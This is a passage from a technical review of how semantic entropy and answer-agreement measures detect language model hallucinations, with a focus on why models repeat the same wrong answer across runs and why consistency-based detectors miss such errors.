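On question answering, semantic entropy ranked between 11th and 16th of the benchmark's 17 entries, which include two versions of SelfCheckGPT. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a single answer's tokens were, beat it on all four models without any extra runs. On school maths, semantic entropy scored 0.51 and 0.52 with the two Llama models, little better than guessing. The order also changes with the task. On multilingual questions with Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy scored 0.76 and SAPLMA 0.68. SAPLMA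 also needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier did worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), semantic entropy did even worse with four very small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. It tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The best method, asking the model to evaluate its own answer, scored 0.688, and a measure of agreement between five runs scored 0.638. The benchmark has only 600 answers and pools three subject areas whose error rates differ by a factor of up to 37, which may partly explain why semantic entropy was higher for correct answers.

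These benchmarks test how well semantic entropy detects errors, so a low rank does not show that it measures variation badly. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, an accurate measure of variation should give the lowest possible score. Mistakes in grouping the answers are a separate problem, because they make the measured variation itself wrong.

### Answers at different levels of detail

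Mutual entailment separates answers that differ only in how specific they are. If Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", he was born in "New York City", but the reverse doesn't follow, because someone born in the city may have been born in Brooklyn. The algorithm therefore puts the two answers in separate groups. If ten runs were split evenly between them, semantic entropy would be 0.69, the same as if five answers had been New York and five Boston.

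Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered 1998 in some runs and 1 October 1998 in others. Their method flagged a confabulation, although the two answers were compatible.

Researchers who use a large language model to group answers by meaning can specify in the prompt how finely to separate them. The prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) separates answers that differ in "date, number, or specificity". The prompt in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) groups answers that refer to the same real-world thing, so "Paris" and "paris, france" belong together while "22" and "23" do not. The same ten runs could therefore have different entropies under the two prompts. Neither prompt suits every question, because the exact day matters for a payment deadline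 but seldom for the launch of a television service.

A looser rule can also cause trouble by making the entropy depend on the order of the runs. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. That rule would correctly combine "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it would also combine "1998" with "2 November 1998", even though the two full dates conflict. All three answers can end up in one group if the answer with only the year comes first, but if a full date comes first, the other full date starts a new group.

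### Mistakes in comparing two answers

Even when the rule is clear, the software that applies it makes mistakes. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested common tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers chosen to expose the tools' weaknesses.

One of these tools is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar content have similar embeddings. When the researchers changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the embeddings of the two versions had an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Two sentences about the same applicant's monthly income have almost identical embeddings even if the income is $4,200 in one and $5,200 in the other. This is one reason to check numbers and citations separately.

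Inference models tended to make the opposite mistake. They gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the French capital. A full sentence paired with the name alone scored 0.27.

Both mistakes distort semantic entropy. If the software wrongly separates one of ten runs that all mean the same, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. If it wrongly merges the group of two into the group of seven in the earlier example, the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.33. A score of 0.33 can therefore come from runs that all agree or from runs that give three different answers.

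Entailment checks make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than in tests designed to provoke them. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment check was right 92.7 percent of the time on trivia and 95.5 percent on questions about a passage. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that 8 percent of the merged pairs were clearly wrong in an audit of 200 pairs that an inference model had merged. In the same study, replacing exact matching with entailment on two sets of short-answer questions lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. For answers of a few words, exact matching after tidying the text may work better.

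Better tools for comparing answers improve error detection. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a method that attaches the question to each answer before computing its embedding, and uses an embedding model trained to separate sentences with different meanings. Hoche and colleagues trained their own embedding model on answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B, which another model had marked right or wrong. They trained it to place two right answers close together and a right and a wrong answer far apart. Replacing the usual comparison tools with this model improved error detection in 120 of 126 tests. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

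The tool's training data are based on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is false for questions with several correct answers, such as who was US president in 2025. Training on many such questions could teach the tool to treat different facts as equivalent.

### Splitting long answers into claims

Two runs of a long answer can agree on most claims and still differ on one. Mutual entailment between whole loan summaries separates such runs but doesn't show which claim differs. Measuring each claim separately shows where the runs differ. For the first model in the loan example, semantic entropy is 0 for the applicant's income and 0.67 for the recommendation, on which the runs split six to four.

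A model regenerating a sentence from a biography may describe the person's career instead of their family, so comparing the versions does not work well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each biography into claims and write six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions. Their dataset had 150 claims about 21 people, 45 of them false, so the procedure needed 2,700 new answers. It detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Its mistakes came mainly from poorly chosen questions, which sometimes missed a claim's obvious point.

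Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for invented names, dates and citations in long replies from Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, adapted to long text, had an AUROC of 0.71. A simple classifier that uses the model's internal states scored 0.87, and a more elaborate one scored 0.90. Both classifiers work without generating any further text and can flag a doubtful name while the model is still writing. The labels came from another model with web search, and a human who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 percent, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap between semantic entropy and the classifiers is still large.

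### Models that vary too little

Some models give such similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly that there is little variation to measure. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) drew ten answers per question from the instruction-tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For about 12 percent of its wrong answers on one set of questions, all ten outputs were identical.

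They responded by training models to phrase answers in more varied ways. Their full method raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, by an average of about 0.05. Ordinary training without the added variety produced roughly half of that gain. The extra training changes the model, so the measured variation no longer describes the original. That is acceptable for a developer who plans to deploy the retrained model, but not for a bank that wants to know how consistent its current system is.

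Raising the temperature is simpler but also makes answers less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues detected errors best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that sampling details made little difference. Users of models with a fixed temperature can't use either option.

### Human judgments of consistency

Most studies test measures of variation by how well they predict errors. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, argue that consistency is a separate property and that human judgment should be the standard for it. They generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts with three small open models, and asked 2,976 people to rate on a six-point scale how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

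The researchers then compared the human ratings with automatic scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For individual pairs of responses, four common measures had correlations between 0.71 and 0.75. BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, did almost as well (0.74) as the best embedding (0.75). When the researchers averaged each response's similarity to the other nine, the best existing measure was again the embedding, at 0.80. Semantic entropy matched the human ratings less closely.

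The scores were less reliable on requests from real users than on the reading-comprehension questions common in research. For Llama, the embedding's correlation was 0.91 on the reading-comprehension questions but 0.70 on the user requests. A team that tests a measure only on short factual questions is therefore likely to overestimate how well it works in practice.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. The raters agreed moderately with one another, at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rating how similar two statements are also differs from judging whether both can be true. Someone might reasonably rate two long loan summaries as very similar even though they give different incomes.

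### How many runs are enough

Even if the answers are grouped perfectly, an answer that never came up can't be counted. If a model gives an alternative answer with probability q, the probability that it never appears in K independent runs is (1 − q)^K. For an alternative that appears 10 percent of the time, the probability that ten runs all miss it is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how often a model might give a different answer, even when all K runs are identical. Setting (1 − q)^K equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives this limit at 95 percent confidence, q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K). For 15 identical runs, the limit is about 18 percent. A model that gave some other answer 18 percent of the time would still produce 15 identical runs about once in 20 attempts.

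| Runs | Chance of missing a 10% alternative | Largest share of other answers that identical runs leave open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 15 | 21% | 18% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 3% |

The limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so it takes 299 identical runs to lower it to 1 percent. These figures assume that the runs are independent draws. Deterministic software produces the same text every time a request is repeated, so extra runs add no information.

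Small samples also make semantic entropy too low on average, because they miss rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this by comparing estimates from small samples with values based on 100 runs. They borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. When more groups contain only one run, the sample has probably missed more meanings. If k is the number of groups, n the number of runs and f the number of groups with a single run, the estimated number of meanings is kn/(n − f). Ten runs in groups of 7, 2 and 1 give an estimate of 3.3 meanings, while ten runs in one group of 5 and five groups of 1 give an estimate of 12.

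McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. On biomedical questions, the combined correction cut the mean squared error of ten-run estimates by more than half for all five models. But when all ten answers fall into one group, f is 0 and the ecological formula estimates only one meaning, no matter how many rare answers the sample missed.

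More runs do not always improve error detection. *Anchor and Check* reports that ten runs worked no better than five on three models. This is compatible with the sampling arithmetic, because a detector only has to rank answers by how suspect they are, and estimates that are all too low can still rank them correctly. A bank that wants to say how often its system changes a recommendation needs an accurate rate. Even if five runs all give the same recommendation, the system could still give a different one in up to 45 percent of runs.

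## Why a model can repeat the same wrong answer

Running a model more times gives a better estimate of how much its answers vary, but it cannot expose an error that every run repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such errors in models of different sizes and tested whether common detectors find them.

### How common stable errors are

Tan and colleagues start with a model's greedy answer to a question and draw 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. An inference model then checks whether the 16 answers all entail one another. If they do, and the greedy answer is wrong, the researchers count it as a self-consistent, or stable, error. If even one answer has a different meaning, they call the error inconsistent. A larger model decides whether the greedy answer matches the reference answer. A human reviewer checked 300 of its decisions and disagreed with one.

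The number of stable errors depends on the temperature. Suppose a wrong one-word answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and its only rival has 0.1. The chance that all 15 runs give the wrong answer is then 21 percent. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to almost 0.99, and the chance that all 15 runs give it rises to 83 percent. The same model would therefore have fewer stable errors at temperature 1 than at the setting Tan and colleagues chose.

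Researchers tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so stable errors made up a larger share of the total. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 stable errors on 1,000 questions, and a larger one makes 100 of each. The error rate has halved, but the stable share of errors has risen from 25 to 50 percent. These counts do not show whether the two models fail on the same questions. The larger model may have corrected some stable errors and made new ones on other questions.

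An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate for newer models. The researchers asked four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The researchers kept the first answer if the model judged them consistent, and otherwise recorded no answer. The paper gives scores with and without a penalty for errors, and subtracting one from the other yields the error rates.

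| Model | Wrong answers, single run | Wrong answers after the check | Share of errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 67% |

A stable error always passes this check if the model compares its two answers correctly. Some variable errors pass too. If a wrong answer appears in 70 percent of runs and the first run gives it, the second run will match it 70 percent of the time. The last column is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of errors that are stable, about one third for three of the models and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5.

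Claude Opus 4.5 may differ because it gave no answer to about a third of the questions even without the check, while the other three models declined at most 7 percent. If it declined mostly where its answers would have varied, the errors it still made would mostly be consistent ones. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but a related finding fits it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged confident errors less often than replies that admit doubt. A model that learns to decline when its answers vary will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be hard to detect.

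### Why semantic entropy cannot detect them

Semantic entropy gives every stable answer a score of zero, the lowest possible. A stable wrong answer therefore ties with a stable right one, and the AUROC counts each such tie as half a correct ranking.

Suppose every wrong answer in a test is a stable error. Each scores zero, so none can score higher than a right answer. The detector gets credit only for ties, which occur when the right answer is also unanimous and scores zero. If a share s of the right answers is unanimous, then

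AUROC = 0 + ½ × s = s/2.

If every right answer is unanimous, the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If only 80 percent of right answers are unanimous, it is 0.4, which is worse than guessing, because the right answers that vary get higher scores than any of the errors. The same calculation applies to every measure that gives unanimous answers its lowest score, including one minus agreement.

Tan and colleagues tested four types of detector on four models and two datasets. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent errors. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the eight combinations.

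| Detector | Evidence it uses | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten runs, grouped by meaning | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | Probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, same dataset | A small classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
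| Probe, other dataset | The same, trained on the other set of questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy is the worst detector of self-consistent errors, though it is among the best at detecting inconsistent ones. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors is below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations, as the formula predicts. The lowest value, 0.36, would mean that about 73 percent of the right answers were unanimous.

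The other two values, 0.52 and 0.54, are higher than the formula allows. Chance alone cannot explain them, because the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 in any sample where all the wrong answers score zero. The likely reason is that Tan and colleagues used 15 samples to identify self-consistent errors but ten to compute semantic entropy. If they drew those ten separately, some sets of ten would include an alternative answer that the 15 had missed. An alternative with a 5 percent chance of appearing in each run has a 46 percent chance of being absent from 15 runs and a 40 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten new ones.

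If a share e of the supposedly stable errors varies in the new runs, and the varying errors score about the same as variable right answers, the AUROC becomes (s + e)/2. A value of 0.52 could arise if 92 percent of right answers were unanimous and 12 percent of the errors were not. Mistakes in grouping could have the same effect by splitting answers that mean the same thing. Some versions of semantic entropy also weight answers by their token probabilities, so even unanimous answers can score above zero.

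The other detectors aren't limited by such a formula, but they also do worse on self-consistent errors. Token probability is a weak guide because an answer that appears in 15 out of 15 runs usually has a high probability, whether it is right or wrong. The probes do best, so a model's internal states must differ somewhat between repeated errors and right answers. Tan and colleagues improved the results further by adding a probe on a second model's internal states.

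### How the mix of errors changes a detector's score

Most studies report one AUROC for all errors together. To compute it, one compares a random wrong answer with a random right one. If a share w of the wrong answers is stable, the wrong answer in the comparison is stable with probability w and variable with probability 1 − w. Provided both types are compared with the same right answers,

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC on stable errors) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on variable errors).

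For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues measured scores of 0.52 on self-consistent errors and 0.92 on inconsistent ones. As an illustration, these two values give the following overall scores.

| Stable share of errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.60 |

Tan and colleagues tested the two types separately, so these figures are not measured results. They show that the score can fall from good to poor while the detector works as well on each type as before. In the earlier example, where the larger model makes half as many errors but twice the share of them is stable, semantic entropy's score would fall from 0.82 to 0.72. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the larger model was less reliable.

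The same effect may explain part of semantic entropy's low scores in the 2026 benchmarks. In OpenHalDet, its average AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on question answering was 0.63. The formula gives that value if about 73 percent of errors are stable, but the actual share could differ because OpenHalDet used different questions and fewer runs. Benchmarks could resolve this by reporting how many of their errors are stable.

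### Errors and gaps in the training data

Tan and colleagues suggest that stable errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later training introduces, but they tested neither cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why models make errors at all. The theory helps separate causes that produce the same error every time from causes that produce different ones.

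The simplest cause is that the model copies errors from its training data. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and it learns the falsehoods in them along with the facts. If 95 percent of the documents that mention a person's birth year give the wrong one, a model that matches its training data will give that year in about 95 percent of runs. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced errors from their training data, so there is good evidence that copying happens, but it is much less clear how many stable errors it causes.

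One finding suggests that copying misconceptions from the web is not the main cause. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong in the same way. If both models had learned these errors from widespread misconceptions, they should share more of them. However, the Llama model is five times as large and may have learned more of the right answers, so comparing two equally capable models would give stronger evidence.

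Gaps in the training data also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues consider facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from other facts. They prove that if a pretrained model's probabilities match how often it is right, its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear, as in the ecological correction for missed meanings.

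But a model that lacks a fact should usually give different wrong answers in different runs. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though Kalai was born in autumn. If a model spread its guesses evenly over the year, two runs would give the same date only 1 time in 365. Missing knowledge produces a stable error only if something else favours one guess, such as a name that often appears in similar documents. The theory therefore supports the claim that missing knowledge causes errors, but missing knowledge does not fully explain why an error repeats.

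Sometimes the model has the information it needs but handles it badly. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word has only one D, so every answer was wrong, but this was not a stable error because the number varied. The model processes the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

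A simpler example from the same paper shows how a model's design can make it repeat an error every time. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from only the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to predict what comes next. It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and likewise for "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. If it always chooses "his mind", it will get the sentence about the woman wrong every time. Modern models use far more of the preceding text, so the example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

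### How later training can fix one answer in place

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on examples, human ratings or automatically graded tasks. This post-training can concentrate probability on a single answer, so that a model whose wrong answers used to vary now tends to repeat one of them.

Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. Before this training, GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning answers it gave a 60 percent probability were right about 60 percent of the time. Afterwards, its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely.

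Post-training could make a model repeat its wrong answers more often. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with two options each, a calibrated model gives one option a probability of 0.6 on every question, and that option is wrong on 40 of them. In 15 runs per question, the model will almost never choose the same option every time, because 0.6^15 is about 0.0005. If post-training raises the probability of the same option to 0.99 on every question, that option is still wrong on 40 questions, but on about 34 of them the model will now give the wrong answer in all 15 runs.

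Ordinary grading rewards this change. With one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess can never score lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. This grading also favours making the same guess every time. A model that chooses between the two options in proportion to its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time on average. If it always chooses the likelier option, it is right 60 percent of the time. Training a model for accuracy therefore also makes it repeat its remaining errors more consistently.

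Human ratings may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and software trained to predict their ratings learns the same preference. This could explain why a model states an error without hedging, but it is weaker evidence for why the model repeats that error, since a model could state a different error with equal confidence in every run.

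Post-training can also remove stable errors. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the kind of falsehood that a model might learn to repeat consistently during pretraining. It is therefore uncertain whether post-training increases or decreases the number of stable errors overall. Tan and colleagues counted errors only in models that had gone through post-training, so their figures don't show its effect. A direct test would count one model's stable errors before and after post-training.

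### Prompts that override known facts

A model can also repeat an error on a question it normally answers correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then added text before each question and kept the cases where the greedy answer became wrong.

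They used two such texts. In the "Child" setting, the writer asks for help with a big school project and says that some of it is hard to understand. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, two students are taking a difficult test on which they need only half marks to pass and a guess is better than a blank. This text also includes deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither text contains any information about the answer.

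The researchers measured the model's certainty about each wrong answer in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token;
- the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest first tokens;
- semantic entropy, where a low value means high certainty.

For each measure of certainty, the researchers set a threshold above which an answer counted as certain. They chose the threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made the threshold stricter than the natural proportions would have. Even so, between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers counted as certain.

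High certainty in this sense is a weaker requirement than stability. For one model in the Child setting, the threshold for the first token's probability was 0.5. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.5 would appear in all 15 runs about once in 33,000 sets of 15, and one with a probability of 0.9 about once in five sets. Stable errors therefore probably make up a smaller share than 10 to 40 percent.

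The errors above the threshold occurred on the same questions in both settings more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's high-certainty errors on TriviaQA in the two settings, measuring certainty by the first token's probability. Of the questions with such an error in either setting, 27 percent had one in both, while random selections of the same number of errors overlapped by about 4 percent.

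The two texts are unusual, so a follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added more natural ones, including ordinary instructions to be clear and factual, informal requests in the voice of a particular character, and appeals for accuracy. The researchers now treated a fact as known if one greedy answer and five sampled answers all matched the reference. By that standard, three base models (models with no post-training) knew roughly two thirds of the answers in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of questions from web searches.

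The models got 4 to 14 percent of the known questions wrong. The ordinary instructions caused nearly as many errors as the Alice-Bob text. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" and one sample question. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9 to 43 percent of the errors under ordinary instructions were above the certainty threshold. Multiplying the extremes suggests that high-certainty errors affected between 0.3 and 6 percent of the questions the models could answer.

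The researchers also tested whether the models contained the missing answers. They took the average difference between a model's internal states for right and wrong answers, and added it to those states as the model answered. This "steering" might bring out a fact the model has, but it can't supply one the model never learned. Steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent of those on unknown ones. The gap supports the distinction between known and unknown facts, though steering failed on most errors of both types.

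*HACK* also compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions, which gives some evidence about the effect of post-training. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, 11 percent of the base Mistral-7B's errors on TriviaQA were high-certainty, compared with 23 percent for the instruction-tuned version. On Natural Questions, the share rose from 20 to 31 percent. But when certainty was measured by the first token's probability, the share on Natural Questions fell from 40 to 29 percent. Semantic entropy compares whole answers, so it is closer to what a user sees across repeated runs. The results therefore suggest that post-training makes errors more consistent, but one small model is weak evidence.

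Of the three causes, prompts have the best experimental support, because the researchers produced the errors by changing the text around a question. Their results also show that whether an answer counts as "known" depends on the question's wording. Kim and colleagues use this to classify errors. They repeat a question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", after people's tendency to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call the error a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that change at random between runs, so the term can mean nearly opposite things in different papers.

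A model that can answer a question correctly may do so for only a few wordings of it. For the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues found, a Gemma model answered the median question correctly on only 17 percent of paraphrases, and a Llama model on 13 percent. A model that repeats a wrong answer to one wording may therefore still have the fact, and no number of failed paraphrases can rule that out, because the next one might succeed.

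### Errors that follow from earlier errors in a long answer

In a long answer, one error can lead to others. In the loan example, the second model's false income figure led, by correct arithmetic, to a false repayment share and then to approval. The later statements are wrong, but they are unlikely to vary much because they follow from what the model has already written.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied this process in long factual answers from small open models. A version of Claude with web search split each answer into claims and marked those it could not support. Chakrabarti then examined how the answering model's uncertainty changed around the first unsupported claim. Uncertainty was measured as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one dominates.

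To have something to compare this with, Chakrabarti also scored each text with a larger model. For every candidate token x, the difference between the two models is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x),

where p is the smaller model's probability and q is the larger model's. The average of δ over the tokens the smaller model might choose measures how far the two models disagree overall. The variance of δ measures how much the disagreement differs from token to token. Chakrabarti calls this variance "decoding risk". It depends on q, so no one can calculate it from the smaller model's own probabilities or repeated runs.

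The results for Qwen3-8B, including the standard deviation of δ, are below. They are in nats, except for the half-life, which is the number of tokens it takes for half of the rise to disappear.

| Measure | Before the first unsupported claim | At its first token | Level it settles at afterwards | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own uncertainty | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of δ | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

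The model's uncertainty rises sharply as it begins the claim and drops almost at once, while its disagreement with the larger model lasts a few tokens longer. Chakrabarti concludes that the model continues in a confident but risky state. The figures support only a modest version of this conclusion, because both measures settle about 10 percent above their starting level. The disagreement also has a half-life of 4.4 tokens, which is shorter than many claims, so it can't easily explain errors several sentences later.

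There is stronger evidence that one error tends to follow another within an answer. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-8B made an unsupported claim 50 percent of the time after another unsupported claim and 29 percent of the time after a supported one. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the figures were 80 and 74 percent. Some of this difference could arise because claims about obscure parts of a topic appear next to each other, and the model would have been wrong about all of them anyway.

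An intervention by Chakrabarti partly answers that objection. When the two models' predictions differed sharply, Chakrabarti adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent, depending on the model. Topic difficulty alone can't explain the drop, because the topics were the same. But the method requires running a larger model alongside the smaller one, and the figures come from the best setting for each model, chosen after the results were in. Chakrabarti therefore describes them as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve.

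Chakrabarti also tested whether semantic entropy detects the later errors. An inference model judged whether each of 25 runs of the original prompt supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither, and Chakrabarti computed the claim's entropy over these three groups. In four Qwen3 models, entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that came first. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.255 nats for the first claims and 0.167 nats for the later ones. The later claims were therefore harder to detect with this method, and they were nearly four times as numerous.

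Low entropy in this test can mean that most runs never mention the claim, rather than that they repeat the same falsehood. If one run invents a detail and the other 24 don't mention it, those 24 fall into the group that neither supports nor contradicts the claim, and the entropy is only 0.17 nats. The detail then looks almost as consistent as a fact that all 25 runs state. Anyone who applies semantic entropy to single claims in this way should also count how many runs address the claim, because the score can be equally low whether the runs omit the claim or agree on it.

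## How well agreement between answers predicts correctness

Checking whether a model's answers agree cannot detect an error the model repeats every time, but agreement could still be a useful guide to correctness if such errors are rare. Its usefulness depends on how often consistent answers are right, and on how much more often they are right than answers that vary.

### Agreement on difficult questions

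Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each member drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and compared two conditions on the same questions: nano and mini, mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step, or mini and GPT-4.1.

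In all twelve combinations of condition and benchmark, questions with higher agreement were more likely to have a correct majority answer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and all remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

These correlations understate how well agreement predicts correctness, because a majority answer is scored only 0 or 1, which keeps the correlation below 1. If no two questions have the same level of agreement and a share p of the majority answers is right, the highest possible rank correlation is √(3p(1 − p)). That is 0.87 when half the majority answers are right, and 0.65 when 17 percent are, as for GPT-4.1 on AIME. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses Ding's data and reports AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement. At 0.61, agreement separates right answers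 from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing would.

A developer might accept an answer automatically if at least 80 percent of runs agree on it. The table shows how this rule would have worked on GPQA. The last column can be calculated from the other two and each model's overall error rate.

| Condition | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
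| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

Accepting only answers with at least 80 percent agreement separates right answers from wrong ones best for mini with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1 passed this threshold most often, but its accepted answers were right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for its majority answers on all GPQA questions. Many of its errors also recurred between runners who had written different prompts. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, it was confidently wrong for every runner who tested it.

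The audit has several limits. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and, unlike many newer models, does not reason at length before answering. The runners may have shared code, and they did not record the version of each model. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did (0.89 against 0.82), and each model's majority answer was right 48 percent of the time. The repeat was too small to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well for GPT-4.1. The ambiguous and mislabelled GPQA questions also make the rate of confident errors look higher than it is.

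Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the runs reach a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 runs instead of 50, and its majority answers were wrong exactly as often as those from all 50. Such a rule can save runs even when the majority answer is false, because it only requires that more runs would not change the majority. If the first 15 runs give the same false answer, another 35 will rarely change the majority.

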